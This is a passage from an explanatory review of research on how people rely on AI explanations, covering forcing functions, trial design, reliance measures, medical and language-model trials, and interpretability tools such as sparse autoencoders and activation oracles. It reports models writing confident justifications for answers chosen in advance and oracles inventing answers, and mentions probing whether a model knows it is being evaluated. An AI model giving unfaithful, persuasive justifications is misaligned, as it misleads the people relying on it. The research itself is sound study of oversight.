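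The five experiments had 731 different participants, because the second and third reused people from earlier ones. They are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes. But the drawn path was an ideal explanation, since it crossed a wall exactly when the answer was wrong. A feature attribution doesn't show errors so visibly. The stakes were also low, and some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to check than a tired employee would be.

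### Making people think first

A developer can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, instead of making the answer easier to check. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence.

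They showed 199 crowd workers photographs of meals. The task was to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs did one of the following:

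- showed the suggestion only if the person clicked a button
- asked for the person's own answer first, then showed the suggestion and let them change their mind
- made the person wait 30 seconds for the suggestion

The table gives the results for the first step, choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
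| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people with the forcing designs chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. For the whole task, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

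People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system often, though neither difference was statistically significant. Across all the designs, people tended to do worst on the AI's errors with the systems they trusted and liked most. A developer who picks the design users say they prefer may therefore pick the one that makes them most likely to miss the AI's errors.

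Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They conclude that the forcing designs mostly helped the half who enjoy it more. When the AI was wrong, that half went from 2% to 11% correct on the whole task, while the other half went from 3% to about 6%, which was not a significant gain. But the two halves improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The evidence that forcing widens the gap between the two halves is therefore fairly weak.

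Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists cognitive forcing among the methods that improve appropriate reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

The kind of thinking that a prompt asks for also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed a language model's plan for a writing task, along with the model's draft. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the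 most and did not increase mental load. Combining the two kinds of question may even have been counterproductive. But in separate interviews, users found the "what if" questions more helpful, which is another reason not to rely on users' ratings.

### Less overreliance, but not better judgement

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested whether interventions like these help people tell good advice from bad. They gave 400 crowd workers two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to count the contents of jars in two photographs. People answered each question alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers arranged for about half the advice to be wrong.

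One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. A second also saw a reminder to verify the advice. A third saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an argument that never stated the answer, or a calculation without its last step, so they had to work out what the model was recommending.

The results below are for the logic questions and cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last column is the first figure divided by the second, so 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often.

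| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

An intervention can reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance if it makes people warier of all advice, right or wrong. Highlighting made people follow wrong advice 18 percentage points less often, but it also made them follow right advice 14 points less often. If the advice is right in half of disagreements, the share of correct decisions about whether to follow it rises only from 55% to 57%. A general increase in caution does more harm when the model is better. If the advice were right in 90% of disagreements and people behaved the same way, the share of correct decisions would fall from 64% to 53%.

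Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio on the logic questions, and no intervention did for the jars. When people had to finish the calculation themselves, the share who moved their estimate towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Many apparently decided the advice was not worth the arithmetic, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

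The finding of "generally no gain" may have missed a real improvement. The experiment had enough people to detect an increase of about 0.4 in the ratio, and leaving the answer implicit raised it by 0.37 on the logic questions. Everyone also answered alone before seeing any advice, which is itself a forcing function, so the other interventions might do more for people who see the advice straight away.

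The reminder's success is surprising because it was the simplest intervention and did not identify which answers were wrong. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, and their participants saw only four questions. Blanchard and colleagues find weak and mixed evidence for general warnings. They cite an experiment in which telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In one study they cite, this improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task.

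### Long tasks and unclear ones

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite of what the maze experiments might suggest about saving explanations for hard cases. Their 200 participants read short biographies and judged whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A model with 89% test accuracy suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw LIME highlights on the words that counted for and against that answer.

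The experiment focused on 14 biographies that the model got wrong. To measure their difficulty, the researchers looked at how far people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share of people who gave the most common answer, the difficulty is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

With five professions to choose from, a is at least 0.2, so d runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when people agree no more than they would by guessing. The biographies had d values from 0.10, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where 47% did.

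On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted slightly more. Even on easy biographies, people with either kind of AI support did worse than people working alone when the model was wrong. The evidence for the pattern is modest, since it was statistically significant for how often people agreed with the model's errors (p = 0.039) but not for how often they gave the right answer (p = 0.118).

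The two findings are compatible because "hard" means different things in them. A large maze is hard because it takes a long time, but it has one clear answer, and a drawn path shortens the check. An ambiguous biography is hard because the reader doesn't know the answer, even though it takes no longer to read than an obvious one. Seeing which words the model used gives the reader nothing to check its answer against. In the formula above, the path lowers t, while ambiguity lowers c, the share of errors that a check catches. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ambiguous decisions call for information about the subject itself, such as references to medical literature, instead of an explanation of how the model works.

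### What a designer can choose

Asking people for their own answer first ensures that they have thought about the case and gives them something to compare with the model's answer. But it takes the full time of doing the task in each case. That may be acceptable for a diagnosis, where the model serves as a second opinion, but it defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save work.

A delay is easier to build and doesn't require an answer, but people may not spend it thinking. At $20 an hour, the 30-second wait in the meal experiment would cost $0.17 per case, whether easy or hard, if the worker did nothing else in the meantime. That is more than checking was worth in the example at the start.

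Showing the model's prediction and explanation only on request saves reading time for people who don't need them. But people who are confidently wrong may not ask, and so miss a correction the model could have given them. A milder version shows everyone the prediction and gives the explanation on request. This also saves reading time, but someone who already believes the prediction has little reason to ask for the explanation.

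Selective display means showing the aid, and asking people for effort, only where an error is likely. In the worked example, suppose a confidence score flags 20% of cases and these contain half of the errors. The error rate among flagged cases is then 25%, so a check saves $0.30 and is worthwhile even if it takes 30 seconds. Among the rest, the error rate is about 6% and a check saves only $0.075, which justifies 10 seconds but not 30. But if people check only the flagged cases, they miss half of the errors, including those where the model was wrong with high confidence. People may also start to assume that unflagged answers are safe.

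Buçinca and colleagues recommend using the strongest interventions only where they are likely to improve the decision, taking into account both the AI's uncertainty and the person's motivation, but they did not test this strategy. It would need a second model to predict when a person is about to make a mistake, and the developer would have to check that model too.

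## Testing the aid on people

After choosing a display and deciding when to show it, a developer has to test whether it helps by running a trial in which people do the real task. The result depends heavily on which groups the tester compares and on how many of the model's mistakes the participants see.

### Setting up the trial

The tester collects cases with known answers and gets four results on the same cases:

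- the person alone
- the model alone
- the person with the model's output
- the person with the output and the explanation

The tester compares the results of people using the tool with those of people working alone, to see whether the tool is worth having, and with those of the model alone, to see whether the people contribute anything. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the tester compares people who saw it with people who saw only the model's output. If the finished product will show a confidence score, both of these groups should see it.

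Researchers have often drawn conclusions without closely examining the model's own score. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight earlier experiments in which explanations improved people's performance, and conclude that the model alone would have done better in every one. In one experiment, people judging fake hotel reviews were correct 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the model was correct 87.0% of the time.

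The test cases must also include wrong model outputs. The pilot study in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so it could not reveal overreliance, as the researchers acknowledge.

The test also needs to include many wrong outputs. Suppose people accept half of the wrong outputs, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. By the standard formula, the tester needs just under 400 judgements of wrong outputs in each group, and more in practice because judgements by the same person resemble each other. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, getting 400 of these takes about 4,000 judgements per group, or 200 people judging 20 cases each.

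Testers tend to include more errors than the model would normally make, because this makes the test cheaper. But people who keep running into mistakes may become warier than they would be at work. Overall accuracy in the test is also a poor guide to accuracy at the model's normal error rate. It helps to measure people's responses to good and bad advice separately, then estimate how accurate the same behaviour would be at the normal error rate.

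### Useful advice taken and correct answers kept

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures for this, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. Each participant answers alone, sees the model's output, and answers again.

Relative AI reliance measures how often people take useful advice. It is the share of cases where the person ended with the right answer, out of all the cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right.

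To measure relative self-reliance, the tester takes the cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong, and calculates the share in which the person stayed right.

An invented example with 100 cases shows why both are necessary. The person working alone is right on 70 cases, and the model is right on 80.

| Before any advice | Cases | Right in the end, output only | Right in the end, with explanation |
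|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Only the model right | 22 | 11 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 80 |

With the explanation, people take 18 of 22 pieces of useful advice instead of 11, so relative AI reliance rises from 50% to 82%. But they keep 4 of their 12 correct answers instead of 9, so relative self-reliance falls from 75% to 33%.

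A tester who looked only at accuracy would report an improvement from 78 to 80. But the model scores 80 by itself, so the person adds nothing to its accuracy. The explanation has also made the person less than half as good at catching the model's mistakes, which matters if that is what they are employed to do.

Now suppose the model moves to a place where it is right only half the time. Both are right on 40 cases, only the person on 30, only the model on 10, and neither on 20. If people behave as before, the scores are

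output only: 40 + 0.75 × 30 + 0.50 × 10 = 67.5

with explanation: 40 + (4/12) × 30 + (18/22) × 10 = 58.2

The person would have scored 70 alone. Both displays now do harm, and the explanation does far more of it.

The explanation's effect on accuracy depends on M, the number of cases where only the model is right, and P, the number where only the person is right. In this example, the explanation adds 0.318 × M correct answers and loses 0.417 × P, so it raises accuracy only if M is more than about 1.3 times P. M was 1.8 times P in the original 100 cases, so accuracy rose, but only 0.33 times P in the new place, so the same behaviour lowered it. People would probably notice that a model was wrong half the time and trust it less, so the 58.2 figure illustrates a risk and is not a reliable forecast.

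The two measures leave out anyone who starts with a wrong answer, sees wrong advice and still arrives at the right answer. They also require people to answer before they see the advice. This makes them think first, so the trial may find less overreliance than the finished tool will cause. A tester can avoid this second problem by having a separate group work alone and recording only how often the others accept right and wrong outputs, but then cannot tell which participants would have been right without the model.

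Researchers use different names for the same behavior. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, switching from a wrong answer to the model's right one is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. It is safer to compare the underlying counts than the labels.

Real experiments have found the same trade-off as in the example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with feature attributions alone. They lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. These ranges are so wide that either effect could be trivial or large.

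*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations with advice that either combined the different kinds of input into a single recommendation or kept them separate. Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and 3.8 points with separate advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers rightly warn against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

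### Models about as good as the person

An explanation that only makes people agree with the model more often will look helpful when the model is much more accurate than they are. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing cases on which the model was about as accurate as people.

The study recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 per condition completed the main task. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with 50 book reviews, and some answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. People who judged reviews earned 5 cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they couldn't reach by always following the model.

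Every participant who had help saw the model's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short written argument for an LSAT question. One version supported only the model's answer, another also supported its second choice, and an adaptive version added support for the second choice only when the model was less confident.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the model scored 84% alone, and people shown the model's answer and confidence scored 89%. Outperforming both the person alone and the model alone is called complementary performance, and all the assisted groups achieved it in all three tasks. People given an explanation of the model's answer scored 88% on beer reviews. In all three tasks, no version of the explanations helped people significantly more than the answer and confidence alone, even when a human expert had chosen the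 highlights.

Splitting the results by whether the model was right makes the reason clearer. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. But on book reviews, the explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after seeing a few obvious ones. They could learn this because the software showed them after every answer whether they were right, which a loan officer may not find out for years.

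The adaptive version made people disagree with the model more when its confidence was low, but this didn't significantly raise accuracy. That may be because the model was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in each set that fell below the confidence threshold, so doubting its answers more on all of them could easily introduce as many errors as it corrected.

Meta-analyses have found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that combinations of people and models did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites another meta-analysis in which people decided no better with a model and its explanations than with the model alone. Explanations could still affect decisions, since an average near zero is what one would expect if they often help when the model is right and hurt when it is wrong.

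### Lay people and physicians

A dermatology trial published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 tested explanations on people with very different levels of knowledge. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives detailed results. Its figures match the headline figures that Xu gave in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* after the trial was published.

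In the first part, 623 lay people each judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged every photograph with and without the model's help. For every participant, the model was right on ten photographs and wrong on two. The table shows how the model's help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
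|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Same, with a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Same, with similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Same, with a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The written explanation looks best in the first column, but the differences in that column are not statistically significant. When the model was wrong, the written explanation did significantly more harm than the plain prediction (p = 0.035).

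As in the 100-case example, the best display depends on the model's accuracy. By these figures, the written explanation beats the plain prediction only if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people stopped making. With the model's help, people's accuracy rose by about 11 points on harmless moles and about 6 points overall. Since half the photographs showed melanomas, accuracy on those can have risen by only about 1 point, even though missing a melanoma is much worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one.

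The written explanations came from GPT-4V, a model that reads images and text and was several generations old when the trial was published. A separate classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V wrote a justification for it, so the text could not report the classifier's actual reasons. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole as lopsided. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. A newer model might write more careful explanations or just more convincing ones, and we can't tell which from this trial.

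The lay people don't seem to have judged the content of the explanations very closely. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the model was right, written explanations improved lay people's accuracy about 12 points more than heat maps did, even among explanations the dermatologists rated poorly.

In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for a photograph of a skin condition. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. Help from a model that was right in about 79% of cases raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their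 average accuracy was highest in that condition, but the 8-point gap between the plain prediction and the written explanation could be chance (p = 0.268).

The evidence that physicians resist bad advice is weaker than it sounds, because physicians who are right only one time in nine have few correct answers to lose. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, which makes about 380 judgements for the whole group. If they were as accurate on these cases as on the others, only about 44 of those judgements, spread over four displays, were right to begin with. A physician could also replace a wrong diagnosis with the model's equally wrong one, which would be overreliance but would not change accuracy. To detect this, the tester has to record how often people adopt the model's wrong answer.

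A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence, since the students deferred to the model more than the physicians did. But the trial called participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the model was right. Someone who is bad at diagnosis can fit this definition without following any advice. This may also partly explain why deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%).

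Other trials with doctors have had conflicting results on whether explanations add any benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as low risk for bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

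*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% when shown a model's predictions and 82.7% when also shown explanations (p = 0.013). The score is the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless moles they cleared. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Still, a specialist can check an explanation in dermatologists' terms against the skin itself, while a saliency map on a brain scan offers much less to check.

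### Explanations from language models

Many people now use language models for questions they can't answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) imitated this by giving 125 high school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

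There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the model's answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the long working text that the model produces before its answer, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the text for these last two groups afterwards.

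Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The "gap" column below is the percentage of right answers that people accepted minus the percentage of wrong answers they accepted, so a larger gap means better judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
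| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

By Palod and colleagues' own definition of false trust, reasoning traces and one-sided arguments reduced it compared with showing no explanation, although their paper reports an increase. The group without an explanation had the highest false trust of all. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

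They also call the two-sided arguments the only condition that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet the reasoning traces produced the same overall accuracy (60.4%) and almost the same gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. People who read two-sided arguments accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read reasoning traces, but also fewer right ones, which is better if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

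Even that 7-point gap may be due to chance, which would often produce a gap that large when each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The larger rise in accepting right answers, from 60% to about 75%, is more likely to be real. Showing both sides deserves a bigger trial, but this evidence alone isn't enough for a developer to adopt it.

False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did here, but the model were right 90% of the time, false trust would be about 9% with no explanation and 7% with either the trace or the two-sided arguments. The acceptance rates are easier to apply to other settings.

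### Asking people what they think

People's answers about whether an aid helps are a poor guide to their decisions, although asking is easier than watching what they do with the aid. Sun compared participants' reports of how much they relied on a system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who said they relied on the system more tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less.

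Explanations can also raise people's ratings of a model's help without improving their performance. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of people who saw adaptive explanations from an expert found the model's help useful on beer reviews, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for books, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

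Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though the traces came from the model that produced the answer and the one-sided arguments came from a different model. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, the figures were 35.6% and 66.7%. These comparisons aren't randomised, and muddled traces may be more common when the answer is wrong. Even so, a developer who kept only the explanations that users liked would discard some of the most useful warnings that an answer might be wrong.

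Medical studies often collect only users' ratings. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. These increases are useful only if the dermatologists were also right more often. Even among the eight stronger studies in the medical imaging review, one was a survey of 97 clinicians, and another compared three kinds of explanation by asking 118 non-experts about understanding, trust and satisfaction.

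### Easier tasks in place of the real one

Another shortcut is to replace the decision with a simpler task, such as guessing what the model will predict. The usual name for this, a proxy task, comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Bansal and colleagues cite the paper to explain why they measured final decisions. They argue that testing how well people guess the model's output can lead to the wrong conclusion about how well they will do with its help.

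In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the small model's workings were best at guessing its predictions but worse at correcting its big mistakes. A developer who had tested only how well people guessed the predictions would have confidently shipped the transparent version. Testing whether people can guess the model's output is sensible for an engineer who needs to know how the model behaves, but it can't replace testing the decisions people make with the model's help.

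A trial can also test the right task on the wrong people. Irons and colleagues had members of the public check facts about threatened animals. This is close enough to the real work for a simple fact, but perhaps not for a summary of a study's findings. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the results for lay people and physicians in the dermatology trial can't be compared directly, because the two groups did different tasks. Both groups also worked only from a photograph. A physician in a clinic can touch the skin and ask how long the rash has been there, which may make it easier to notice that the model is wrong.

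### Controls for an empty explanation

If people do better with an explanation, they may have used what it contains, or they may have looked at the case for longer. A control group can separate these effects if it sees an explanation that looks the same as the real one but carries no information about the case. In the fake-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, random highlighting produced most of the gain that LIME's highlighting did, so most of LIME's apparent benefit did not depend on which words it highlighted.

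*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes how to build a stricter version for doctors. The model recommends an insulin dose, and its explanation lists the patient's features and how much each contributed. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the features and contributions so that they no longer matched, and experts checked that none of the new pairs made medical sense. The doctors chose a dose on their own, again after seeing the model's dose, and once more after seeing the faulty explanation, without knowing it was faulty. If doctors gain as much confidence from the faulty explanation as from the real one, their confidence is no evidence that the real one works. Ten cases are too few to measure this precisely, but the procedure is easy to copy.

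When each person sees the displays in a fixed order, as in the neurosurgeon study, the participant has already had two chances to look at the scan before the saliency map appears. Any improvement at the last step could therefore come from the extra look. Giving different people different displays avoids this but requires more participants. An option that needs fewer is to ask some participants for a third judgement with no new information and see how much they improve anyway.

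### When the trial itself causes overreliance

Some trials count accepting the model's answer as a failing even though their setup makes it the sensible choice. In the dermatology trial, lay participants averaged 75.8% with the model's help, but would have scored 83.3% by accepting every prediction. Unless they could tell which predictions were wrong, they would have done better by deferring more. The result doesn't show that the participants were careless, but it still matters because people at home with a worrying mole are in much the same position.

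Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not check. They reason that people who can solve a problem don't need the explanation, so testing them would hide differences between types of explanation. That is a fair way to compare how persuasive explanations are, but it removes what Fok and Weld consider the main way an explanation could help, which is making an answer easier to verify. The results therefore apply to someone asking about a subject they don't know, and shouldn't be used to predict how an accountant will treat a model's reading of a balance sheet.

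Some of the overreliance in these studies may come from the instructions given to the explaining model. The one-sided arguments in the Palod experiment, the explanations in the trial by Irons and colleagues, and GPT-4V's explanations in the dermatology trial all came from models told to justify an answer chosen in advance. A developer should test the text that the finished product will show, including any objections or doubts it would normally contain, and use the model's real mistakes instead of invented ones.

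An experiment can also make participants more careful than they would be at work, by telling them after each case whether they were right, paying them for accuracy, showing them an unusual number of errors or asking for their own answer first. No single experiment can avoid all these effects, so a tester can learn a lot by varying one of them. For instance, if the explanation seems to help when half the outputs are wrong but not when a tenth are, its benefit probably depends on people already being suspicious. These experiments also last only an hour or so, which is too short to show how months of use affect people's own knowledge.

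## Building tools for inspecting the model itself

The people in these trials mostly had to judge one answer at a time. An engineer deciding whether to release a model can do things they couldn't, such as running the model thousands of times, changing its inputs, and reading or altering its activations.

### Changing the input and watching the output

The simplest tools don't use the model's internals. Google's What-If Tool plots a dataset as points. If the dataset contains loan applicants, an engineer can click on one, change the income and see the new prediction, or find the most similar applicant with the opposite outcome. The engineer can also compare error rates between groups. Google's Language Interpretability Tool is a similar tool for language models. For instance, someone could replace "he" with "she" throughout a set of sentences and see which outputs change.

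These tools display the model's actual outputs, so what they show is true of the inputs the engineer tries. The engineer still has to choose revealing inputs and read the charts correctly, and reading the charts is harder than it sounds. Kaur and colleagues (2020), whom Biecek and Samek cite on misreading, watched data scientists explore a model and dataset that contained common faults, such as missing values filled in with an average. Some participants used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model, which draws one curve per feature and adds up the results. The researchers then ran a larger survey.

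Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, but many trusted them anyway. Some justified a strange pattern that was really a sign of a fault in the data. As in the apartment experiments, an unfaithful explanation can't be the whole problem, because the curves of a generalised additive model are the model.

### Splitting an activation into features

Trying inputs doesn't reveal what happens between input and output. An activation might contain thousands of numbers, and a single one of them usually responds to many unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have numbers to store them in, so the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them:

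1. The target model (the one under inspection) reads a large amount of text, and software saves its activations at one layer.
2. For each activation h, the autoencoder calculates a strength fᵢ for every feature on a long list. Most strengths are zero.
3. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a rebuilt activation ĥ.
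4. Training adjusts the features to make the following quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes the total strength, with a weight λ that the developer sets. All directions have length 1, so the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by using longer directions.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the list has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, for a total of 2.8. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 2. Both reconstructions have zero error, but using the third feature alone has the lower penalty, so training favours it.

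Šekrst and Geld point out that nothing in the formula requires a feature to mean anything to a person. Software labels the features afterwards by finding the passages where a feature responds most strongly, marking the words that triggered it, and asking a language model what the passages have in common. An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system that writes the labels and scores them.

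In the original way of scoring a label, a second language model reads the label and some new text, then guesses how strongly the feature responds to each word. The label scores well if the guesses match the real strengths. A bad label can fail this test, but Šekrst and Geld repeat a warning from the OpenAI researchers who first automated it that a label can also pass by describing something that merely accompanies what the feature responds to. For example, if a feature responds to bad news and nearly all the bad news in the test text comes with an apology, "apologies" will score almost as well as "bad news", even though it would give the wrong prediction for a rejection letter that doesn't apologize.

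Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people browse such features. A typical page shows the label, the passages that trigger the feature most strongly with the words highlighted, how often the feature responds at each strength, and which next words it makes more or less likely. Visitors can also type in their own text to see whether the feature responds, and trying the rejection letter would take only a few seconds. It is better to treat the label as a guess and the passages as evidence for it.

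### Asking questions about an activation

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only in terms of the features it has learned, which may not include the concept an engineer is looking for. An activation oracle avoids this limit. It is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation in ordinary English, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?"

Developers need activations for which they already know some of the answers to train an oracle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user has told a chatbot to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The developers give the oracle an activation from that conversation and ask how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer mentions quantum paradoxes. The oracle doesn't see the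 conversation, so it has to find the answer in the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident, made-up answers. When the researchers asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it described users choosing a memorable brand name. Training on a single narrow set of questions probably made both problems worse.

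The question can also suggest an answer to the oracle. If an engineer asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may simply guess yes. Another problem is that an engineer who has no idea what is wrong doesn't know what to ask.

### How a natural-language autoencoder works

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a question. It consists of two adapted copies of the target model, called the verbalizer and the reconstructor:

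1. The target model reads some text, and software copies its activation at one token (a word or part of a word). In the main experiments, the activation came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description. At one position in the prompt, the activation takes the place of a word.
3. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets of text.
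4. The reconstructor reads the text and outputs a list of numbers, ĥ. It contains only the layers up to the one that the activation came from.
5. The software compares ĥ with the original activation h.

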